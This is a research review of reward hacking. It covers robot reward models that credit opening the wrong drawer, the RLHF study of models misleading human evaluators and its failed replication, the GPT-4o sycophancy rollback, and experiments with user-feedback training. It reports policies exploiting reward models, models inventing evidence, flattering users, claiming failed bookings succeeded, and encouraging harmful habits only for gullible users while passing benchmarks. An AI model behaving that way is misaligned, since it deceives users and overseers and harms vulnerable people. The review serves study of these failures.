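Robometer's score depends on whether the instruction is about drawers or cups, but hardly on which drawer it names. Asking for the top drawer even raised the score for opening the middle one. RoboReward-8B had the same problem, despite its training on altered instructions. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave an average score of 4.91 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one.

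Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" to cancel the fault makes it worse. Successes then average −0.07, while wrong-drawer openings average +0.02.

### Predicting the failure before training

If average scores decide which outcomes become more common, a developer should be able to predict the problem from the starting policy alone. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, in which a simulated robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The decoy was either blue or almost the same red as the target cube.

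The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, half of which stacked the right cube and half the decoy. It mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Stacking the decoy therefore took the place of stacking the right cube. With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only if the near-red decoy was always in the second position.

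| Position of the right cube and colour of the decoy | Average score, right cube stacked | Average score, decoy stacked | Prediction | Wrong stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position, near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second position, near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First position, near-red or blue | 0.67 | 0.45 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

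All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on the ground-truth reward eliminated wrong stacks, so the task was learnable. In the other two, Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. Swapping two cubes turned a harmful reward into a good one. In the mixed arrangement, Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue decoy. Because the policy made the same choice of position for both decoys, those low scores also taught it to avoid the near-red one.

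The resulting check takes little effort. A developer runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes, scores every attempt and compares the average scores. If no simulator can supply the labels, a person can label the outcomes by watching the videos. The check was correct in all nine experiments where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It is also correct on footage from the physical robot, where the starting policy's wrong-drawer openings had an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all its trials.

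However, the developer has to know which outcomes compete. In the second cube arrangement, wrong stacks averaged 0.52, well above the 0.34 average for all attempts. The comparison that worked for drawers would have predicted more wrong stacks, but they disappeared. The developer also has to anticipate the failure, because unless someone labels wrong-drawer openings separately, they are grouped with all other failures.

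Stronger optimisation can make the problem visible to a developer who watches the success rate. In a separate set of experiments, training kept the policy frozen and adjusted only which of 24 fixed noise patterns it received. In one run on Robometer's score, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. But wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 29 settings in this set.

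### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues propose removing the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, a program redraws the eight frames, leaving the robot where it was but returning every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot pulled out the upper drawer, the new frames show the robot beside a drawer that has not moved.

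This re-rendered reward lowered the average score of wrong-drawer openings from 0.61 to 0.19, but that of successes only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on it raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-drawer openings by 1.9, almost the same changes as with the ground-truth reward. In the cube arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, the re-rendered reward reduced them to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained with this reward in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original scores.

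Redrawing the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer by more than that, and training under this rule reduced successes to 25.

Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore past states. A camera filming a real cabinet cannot show how the scene would have looked with one drawer back in place, so the policy has to train in simulation and then transfer to the robot. Developers with that much access to the simulator's state could often write a ground-truth reward instead, as Luo and colleagues did for comparison. Re-rendering is most useful when the simulator tracks every object but developers don't want to write a separate success test for each instruction.

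It also relies on a clear division between named and unnamed objects, which an instruction like "Clear the table" lacks because it names none of the things the robot should move. Restoring the unnamed objects hides side effects, so a robot that opens both drawers loses no reward. With the objects restored, the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer, whether or not they also succeeded, rose by 4.7 percentage points. It rose by 5.0 points under the ground-truth reward, which also ignores the upper drawer, and by 15.7 under the original Robometer score.

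Luo and colleagues had similar success with a small classifier trained on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. When the classifier was the only reward for the second starting policy, it raised successes by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer openings. The method avoids redrawing frames but needs new labels for each task.

### Learning from scratch with a video reward

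In the drawer experiments, the robot could already do the task some of the time. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, March 2026) set a harder test. Its robots began with random movements and had no demonstrations or ground-truth reward, so they depended on the reward model from start to finish.

SOLE-R1, a model built for this, scores the robot's progress throughout the attempt. It receives the instruction, the first frame, several recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed and gives a progress score between −100 and 100. Its training data included 1.2 million such explanations for 41,000 robot videos. To include failures, the researchers inserted random actions into simulated demonstrations and played parts of real videos backwards, which makes the robot appear to undo its work.

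The tests of SOLE-R1 covered 40 tasks in four simulators and on a physical robot, with only one training run for each physical task. Robots trained on SOLE-R1's scores reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks. With GPT-5 as the reward model, they reached that level on seven tasks, and with Gemini on five. Robots trained with Robometer or RoboReward almost never succeeded outside one of the simulators. Both of these reward models had done better when the starting policy could already do part of the task.

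To see why policies failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success (the highest progress score from the reward model) with true success (the highest ground-truth reward the policy earned). When GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 supplied the reward, many failed policies had high perceived success and almost no true success, because they had found behaviour that earned high scores without completing the task. When SOLE-R1 supplied the reward, failed policies were usually low on both measures. Those policies failed because the scores were too flat or noisy to learn from, not because the policies had found a way to inflate them.

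The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure to its main cause.

| Main error of the reward model | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not determine an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for a scene that merely resembled progress | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
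| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of each model's failures, so they don't show how often each error occurred overall. SOLE-R1 tends to give low scores when the view is unclear. This makes it harder to exploit, but it may also fail to reward a robot that has almost grasped an object.

SOLE-R1 seems to resist exploitation because its training data included examples of failure. When the researchers removed the realistic failed attempts and kept only reversed video, policies exploited it much more often. Removing the written explanations mainly made the scores flatter.

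GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, so these results don't show how easily a policy could exploit the general models of late 2026. Comparing perceived with true success also detects complete failures better than mixed results. In the drawer experiments, Robometer's average score and the success rate rose together, and a policy that opened both kinds of drawer more often would look like a partial success. SOLE-R1 reliably distinguished right from wrong objects in recorded attempts by another policy, which is encouraging, but Luo and colleagues did not include it in their training experiments.

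In a simpler example from June 2026, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and put it in place (*From Demonstrations to Rewards*). The reward was a yes-or-no verdict from a general vision-language model, which the policy learned to exploit. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The verdict was often yes before the assembly was finished, sometimes as soon as the arm had picked up the nut.

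### Misread frames and missing facts

A false positive can arise because the model misreads the frames or because the frames lack the necessary information. One way to tell which is to show the same frames to a careful person. If the person can see what happened, a better model could too, but otherwise any model would have to guess.

Lee and colleagues describe three clips that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 misjudged. It gave full marks to an attempt in which the gripper slid off to one side and the drawer stayed shut, but two out of five to one in which the drawer opened. It described the gripper in the failed attempt as closing around the handle and pulling, which is what usually happens in such videos. These mistakes about the drawer are errors of perception, but the third clip is less clear. The robot holds the toy monkey above the towel, and the model gave full marks for placing it on the towel.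 Lee and colleagues call the toy "obviously hovering" in one place and the final frame ambiguous in another.

The wrong-drawer error is also one of interpretation, because Robometer failed to connect the word "middle" with the correct drawer. Returning the upper drawer to its starting position sharply reduced the score, so the frames showed the drawer's movement and the score reflected it. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on more videos in which a robot performs the requested action on the wrong object.

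Changing the instruction can also reduce misreadings. Gumbsch and colleagues had a second model propose new wordings and kept those that led to fewer mistakes on clips cut from a few demonstrations. In a task of moving a can, the best wording reduced false positives on these clips from 26.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of real successes that the model recognised from 100% to 68.8%. Some wordings worked better despite being factually wrong, such as one that called a blue stick red. On a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, a policy trained this way did as well as one trained with a hand-written test of success. But the clips all came from successful demonstrations, so they may not include the false positives that a policy triggers later.

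Interpreting a video better cannot recover what the camera did not record. In the drawer task, about 43 steps pass between frames, so a brief contact may leave no trace. SOLE-R1 had trouble when a latch released between two of its estimates, when the gripper blocked the wrist camera, and when flipping a switch barely changed the picture. The simulated hand of 2017 was a similar case, because a single camera view did not show its distance from the ball.

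Such cases call for more frequent frames, another camera or a different kind of sensor. Zhang and colleagues suggest also measuring force, touch and the robot's joint positions, which could reveal a loose grip that looks firm on video. They also want tests of whether a reward model can detect when a view is insufficient, because a model that always gives a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low.

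If a reward model can leave an attempt unjudged, developers still have to decide what reward to give it. Suppose they choose a neutral 0.5 for the drawer task, where the starting policy's attempts averaged 0.32. Blocking the camera would then earn a higher reward than a typical attempt, and training would make it more common. A reward of zero would remove that incentive but also penalise real successes that the camera missed.

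## Answers that persuade evaluators, and a failed replication

Evaluators may approve a language model's answer because it is correct, or because the model argues for it well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) reported that standard RLHF made two models more convincing without making them more accurate. Other researchers have since found that, during training, the model in the paper's reading experiments did not see most of the text it had to answer questions about.

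A policy can exploit its reward model without misleading people. One earlier model raised an automatic score by writing barely readable summaries that anyone would reject. A policy never trains against the people who later check its work, so it can mislead them only through weaknesses they share with the reward model. Wen and colleagues asked whether policies mislead people in this way when nobody intends them to.

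### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task used algorithmic problems from a collection called APPS, and the policy had to write a Python program to solve each one. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test for the problem, 34 on average.

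Both starting policies had seven billion parameters. For reading, the researchers trained Llama 2 to imitate existing answers and arguments, and for programming they trained DeepSeek-Coder to imitate reference solutions. They then continued training with one of three rewards:

- **Task-specific reward for reading:** a reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study.
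- **General reward for reading:** a reward model trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' responses.
- **Programming reward:** 1 if the program passed the two easiest official tests, and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward was meant to imitate human checking. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts. True correctness correlated less strongly with the verdicts, at 0.49.

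Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge answers in the reading task. Each freelancer had three minutes per answer, with the passage on screen. Reading 3,700 words takes about a quarter of an hour, so they could check only parts of the passage. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and no evaluator knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The researchers had already dismissed candidates who were careless or who agreed blindly with the model.

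### Where the extra approval went

Each evaluator reported how confident they were that the output was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval. The table shows what changed after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
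| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three experiments. The last column gives the false-positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first experiment, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The first two columns also show which outputs gained approval. Approving an additional wrong output raises both the approval rate and the evaluators' error rate, while approving an additional correct one raises approval but lowers errors. In the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so if correctness had stayed constant, practically all of the extra approval would have gone to wrong programs. By the same calculation, about eight of the nine extra points for reading with the general reward would have gone to wrong answers. RLHF therefore did more than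 make every output look slightly better.

The evaluators tried as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three experiments. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, which had ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

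For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained on the ground-truth reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than under the other rewards. The arguments given for answers to the reading questions were generally unconvincing, since that reward didn't depend on them, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

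### How wrong outputs persuaded people

The evaluators explained their verdicts, and Wen and colleagues used these comments to find out what had misled them. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the starting model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The starting model also sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the model defended one answer consistently, chose quotations that seemed to support it, and made errors about cause and effect that were harder to notice.

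One question was what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money, and supported it with an invented quotation full of figures, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. An evaluator agreed that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The figures were about national economies, so they would not have shown that publishers gained anything even if the quotation had been real.

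In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model also wrote longer, more tangled loops and conditions and used fewer separate functions, so evaluators had trouble following the logic and relied on their tests. For one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout let evaluators find the mistake easily. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% and still satisfied the evaluator.

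Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation may be that programs had to handle easy cases to earn the reward, and the evaluators also tested easy cases. A program that works on two simple inputs will often work on a third, even if the model has learned nothing about evaluators.

The researchers also used a probe to try to detect the incorrect programs from the model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than guessing. Approval training may select programs with hidden faults without the model representing them as faulty, so there would be no concealed knowledge for a probe to find.

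### What the training left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined Wen and colleagues' paper in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the ICLR blog track. They had intended to build on the paper, and with the original code they reproduced its pattern for the general reading reward, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released answered B in 88.5% of cases. These results led them to inspect the code, where they found two faults.

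The first fault was that the policy saw only the beginning of each story, because the code set a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave the full and shortened versions to another language model, GPT-4o, which judged that the shortened version was not enough to settle the answer for 86–88% of the questions. A policy that perfectly answered the questions it had enough text for and guessed on the others would be right only about 56% or 57% of the time, unless the wording of the options gave the answer away.

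The second fault was that both reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but never the story. They could judge whether an argument sounded plausible, but not whether a quotation was real. The paper's main text doesn't mention this. A table in its appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but also from the policy's, even though the policy did see the story's opening.

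These faults change what the flat accuracy means. The model usually lacked the facts it needed, and the reward could not have favoured a correct answer for being correct. Wen and colleagues, however, had presented the experiment as one in which a model could have become more accurate under ordinary training but became persuasive instead.

### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model. Llama 2 could not process enough text, so they switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model with eight billion parameters. They also had the policy write its reasoning before choosing an answer, and rewrote the prompts. The new prompts describe a check that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word.

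With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. A training curve in the re-examination's appendix shows a rise from 36% to 70% instead. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, so the 36% start suggests that some early responses contained no readable answer. The gain from better reading may therefore be smaller than that curve implies.

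To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, which undoes some of the changes to an experiment and keeps the others. They kept the newer model and the new prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

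This second result undermines the claim in the researchers' summary that the reward hacking in the original simulation was due entirely to the missing information. The pattern disappeared in the ablation even though the information was still missing. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it, but the researchers did not test these separately. If the quotation check remained in place, it could have made invented evidence less likely to earn reward, even without the story.

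They also defined reward hacking more strictly, requiring a fall in accuracy, whereas Wen and colleagues had claimed that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. A policy that still guessed at answers but became more persuasive would not count as reward hacking under the stricter definition, but it could mislead evaluators in the way the original paper described.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they did not measure whether people approved fewer wrong answers from the corrected model. They argue that exploiting the reward model is an important precondition for misleading people through RLHF. This is reasonable, but a model that is right 72% of the time can still argue persuasively when it is wrong. They also did not rerun the task-specific reward, though they saw no reason it would avoid the same problems.

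### The programming task and the authors' reply

The programming experiment had milder faults. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. A policy might respond to the limit by writing denser code, which would be harder for people to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain this model. They thought the cuts could explain part of the effect but would have been somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of it.

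Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because real evaluators cannot check a long text for every answer either. They also said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

The reply is stronger for the reward model than for the policy. An evaluator's lack of time is a good reason to limit what the reward model sees, but not to hide the story from the policy, which has to answer the question. Even for the reward model, the simulation was too severe, because the freelancers had the passage on screen and could look up a suspicious quotation, while the reward model could not. Wen and colleagues had also described their method as a standard RLHF pipeline, which readers would not expect to include questions about missing text.

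Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users, whereas this experiment used paid evaluators. They object that the reported numbers are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary RLHF.

### What survives

The human measurements remain valid. People who had the passage and money at stake approved more wrong answers after the training than before it. The re-examination changes the explanation, because it shows that the training gave the model almost no way to earn reward by answering correctly.

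A simplified example shows why persuasion would increase under those conditions. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and 30% of its arguments are persuasive, whether the answer is right or wrong. The reward model cannot check the facts, so it scores persuasive arguments 0.8 and weak ones 0.4. Under the earlier KL formula with β = 0.4, the share of persuasive arguments rises from 30% to 54%, while the share of correct answers stays at 50%. If evaluators approve 70% of persuasive arguments and 40% of weak ones, approval rises from 49% to 56%. The reading experiments had similar results.

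To prevent this, both the policy and the reward model need access to the truth. If only the reward model had the story, it would score correct answers higher, but the policy would have no way to determine the correct answer to a new question. If only the policy had the story, it could find the correct answer but would get no extra reward for giving it, unless true answers were easier to argue for. As with the robot's video frames, a developer can check for missing information by giving a careful person exactly the reward model's input, and should do the same with the policy's input before training.

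The programming result is better evidence about ordinary training. About two thirds of the time, the policy saw the whole problem, and the reward depended on running the program. A wrong program could still earn full reward because the reward checked only two easy cases. Many real evaluators check in the same way. But the experiment had only ten evaluators and an artificial reward, so it cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

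### Newer tests with people

A decisive test would give the policy and the reward model all the material they need, train on approval, and then measure how often new evaluators accept wrong answers. The closest experiment is *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), published a few months before Wen and colleagues' paper. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model, the verifier, would score highly. In the version where the verifier's score was the only reward, contractors who judged the solutions showed no significant change in accuracy over successive rounds of training. This is weak evidence against a general effect, because the researchers say the pilot study behind it had design flaws. They also retrained the verifier each round on solutions with known answers, which most RLHF projects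 cannot do.

Kirchner and colleagues also found that a model's work can become too hard for people to check even when the model isn't rewarded for their approval. When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. Rewarding solutions for being both correct and convincing to the verifier kept them readable, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. The paper leaves tests with people to future work.

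*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives further evidence that approval and honesty can diverge. After RLHF, an evaluator gave more than 80% of a model's responses the highest rating, a 48% increase. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with selected true statements). These are measures of the language, so they don't show how many readers would have believed something false.

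Other recent studies tested people's judgment without training a model on approval. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers to university entrance problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. Each person saw four correct and four wrong answers, and each condition had 25 people.

| What accompanied the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
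|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, a one-sided argument raised people's acceptance of correct answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. With roughly 100 judgments of wrong answers in each condition, the 4-point difference could easily be chance. The figures therefore support a milder conclusion than the paper's claim that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct.

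*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a clear benefit from explanations on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People recovered from 27.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw only its prediction, and from 47.5% when they also saw its explanation. The two studies' results may differ because of what people could check. An LSAT question contains the text needed to answer it, so a reader can compare the explanation with the text, while a hard physics problem requires knowledge that most of Palod and colleagues' participants lacked. The freelancers in the disputed reading study had the relevant text but did not have time to read it.

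Practice may not make evaluators more careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of two-choice questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed some assistants always to argue for the correct answer and others for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, a difference the researchers do not treat as meaningful. Paid raters often work without such feedback.

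Jones and colleagues also found little evidence that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, except when people were already very confident in their own answer. This makes it less likely that a reward model trained on approval will favour correct answers merely because they are easier to defend.

Ratings can be unreliable even when nobody argues with the rater. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people choose between two texts, then secretly swapped some of their choices, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In a separate simulation, Wu trained a reward model on preferences, half of them corrupted, and used it to choose the best of several responses. The chosen responses were no better than random picks, although the model's scores for them kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

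## Thumbs-up as a reward

Unlike paid evaluators, who judge answers to other people's questions, a chatbot user who clicks the thumbs-up button judges an answer to their own question, which may concern their own beliefs, plans or behaviour. User ratings cost the developer almost nothing and come from the people the product is for, but they can reward sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal derived from these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the resulting update within days.

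### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

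OpenAI published two explanations. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes the training. OpenAI fine-tunes a model on examples of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

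The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

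Changes that look harmless separately could together train a model to agree with users more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existing signals score an answer that corrects the user 0.3 higher than one that agrees. Adding a thumbs signal that favours the agreeing answer by 0.2 leaves the correction ahead by 0.1. A second change with the same effect would also pass a test on its own. With both in place, the agreeing answer leads by 0.1, and training begins to make agreement more common.

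OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, showed no cause for concern, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

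The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, the same kind of approval OpenAI had just trained the model to get, so a version that got more thumbs-ups by flattering users would have passed.

OpenAI promised that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In the shorter account, OpenAI also says it plans to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

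### What the diagnosis leaves open

The rollback is good evidence that something in the update made the model more sycophantic. But it removed every change at once, so it can't show which one was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part". It published no comparison between two models that differed only in the thumbs signal, and no figure for that signal's weight. OpenAI also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

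It is unclear whether even the use of thumbs data was new. In a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the data this way for the first time after collecting it for a couple of years. But the shorter account describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of teaching models to follow the company's principles. The new part may have been a separate reward signal for the ratings.

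*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of comparison that OpenAI did not publish. Instead of a thumbs-up, the researchers, at Meta, used the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. They trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart, and then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on this prediction. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness and safety. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

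| Weight on hearts | Hearts received, compared with no weight | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users attach a heart to about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase means roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The model's tone became more cheerful, and it learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

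Because the versions differed only in one weight, this experiment shows that rewarding approval from real users changed the model's behaviour. It didn't measure agreement with false beliefs, so it supports only part of OpenAI's diagnosis. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the model maintained helpfulness and safety alongside the 28% gain, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. They also found that the reward model penalised some justified refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot declines a request. They relied on the separate safety reward to offset this.

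### Training on simulated users

About six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which studied a more extreme case. Approval was the only reward, and some users approved of harmful answers. Language models played the users in four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What the simulated user rewards | What the policy learned |
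|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a flight, hotel, event or restaurant | An apparently successful booking | To claim success after the booking tool failed, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Replies after a choice the user enjoyed | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
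| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training that behaved almost entirely well in these conversations, apart from some of its advice. In each round of training, it talked to simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the policy with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad rather than from comparisons. The updated policy generated the conversations for the next round.

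Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing. Training also increased harmful behaviour in three models from another family, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

The user in the booking conversations can't see the failed call to the booking tool, which is the same problem as with the assistant that hides its error messages. But in the therapy conversations, the user can read everything relevant in the reply and approves of it anyway.

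### Two users in a hundred

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of user in the therapy conversations. The "gameable" users, whose background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved of harmful encouragement. The others, whose notes described them as independent, approved of good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly.

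The share of gameable users matters little because a policy can respond differently to different user descriptions. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouragement raises their ratings by three points but lowers everyone else's by three. A policy that had to treat everyone alike would lose an average of 2.88 points by encouraging them all. A policy that can tell the groups apart can encourage only the gameable users, gaining three points with each and losing nothing with the rest. A smaller group provides fewer training examples, but the reward for exploiting each member stays the same.

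The policy could learn which users were gameable without a description of them as gullible. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable. When the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the policy learned to tell them apart by colour, and faster than it had from descriptions of character. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the policy had to tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

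This makes the behaviour hard to find with ordinary tests. If a model harms 2% of users, a random sample of a hundred conversations contains about two harmful ones, and a standard benchmark may contain none of the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference.

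### Remedies that moved the problem

The researchers first tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. This reduced harm only slightly in the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. But the models scored better on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the fix was working.

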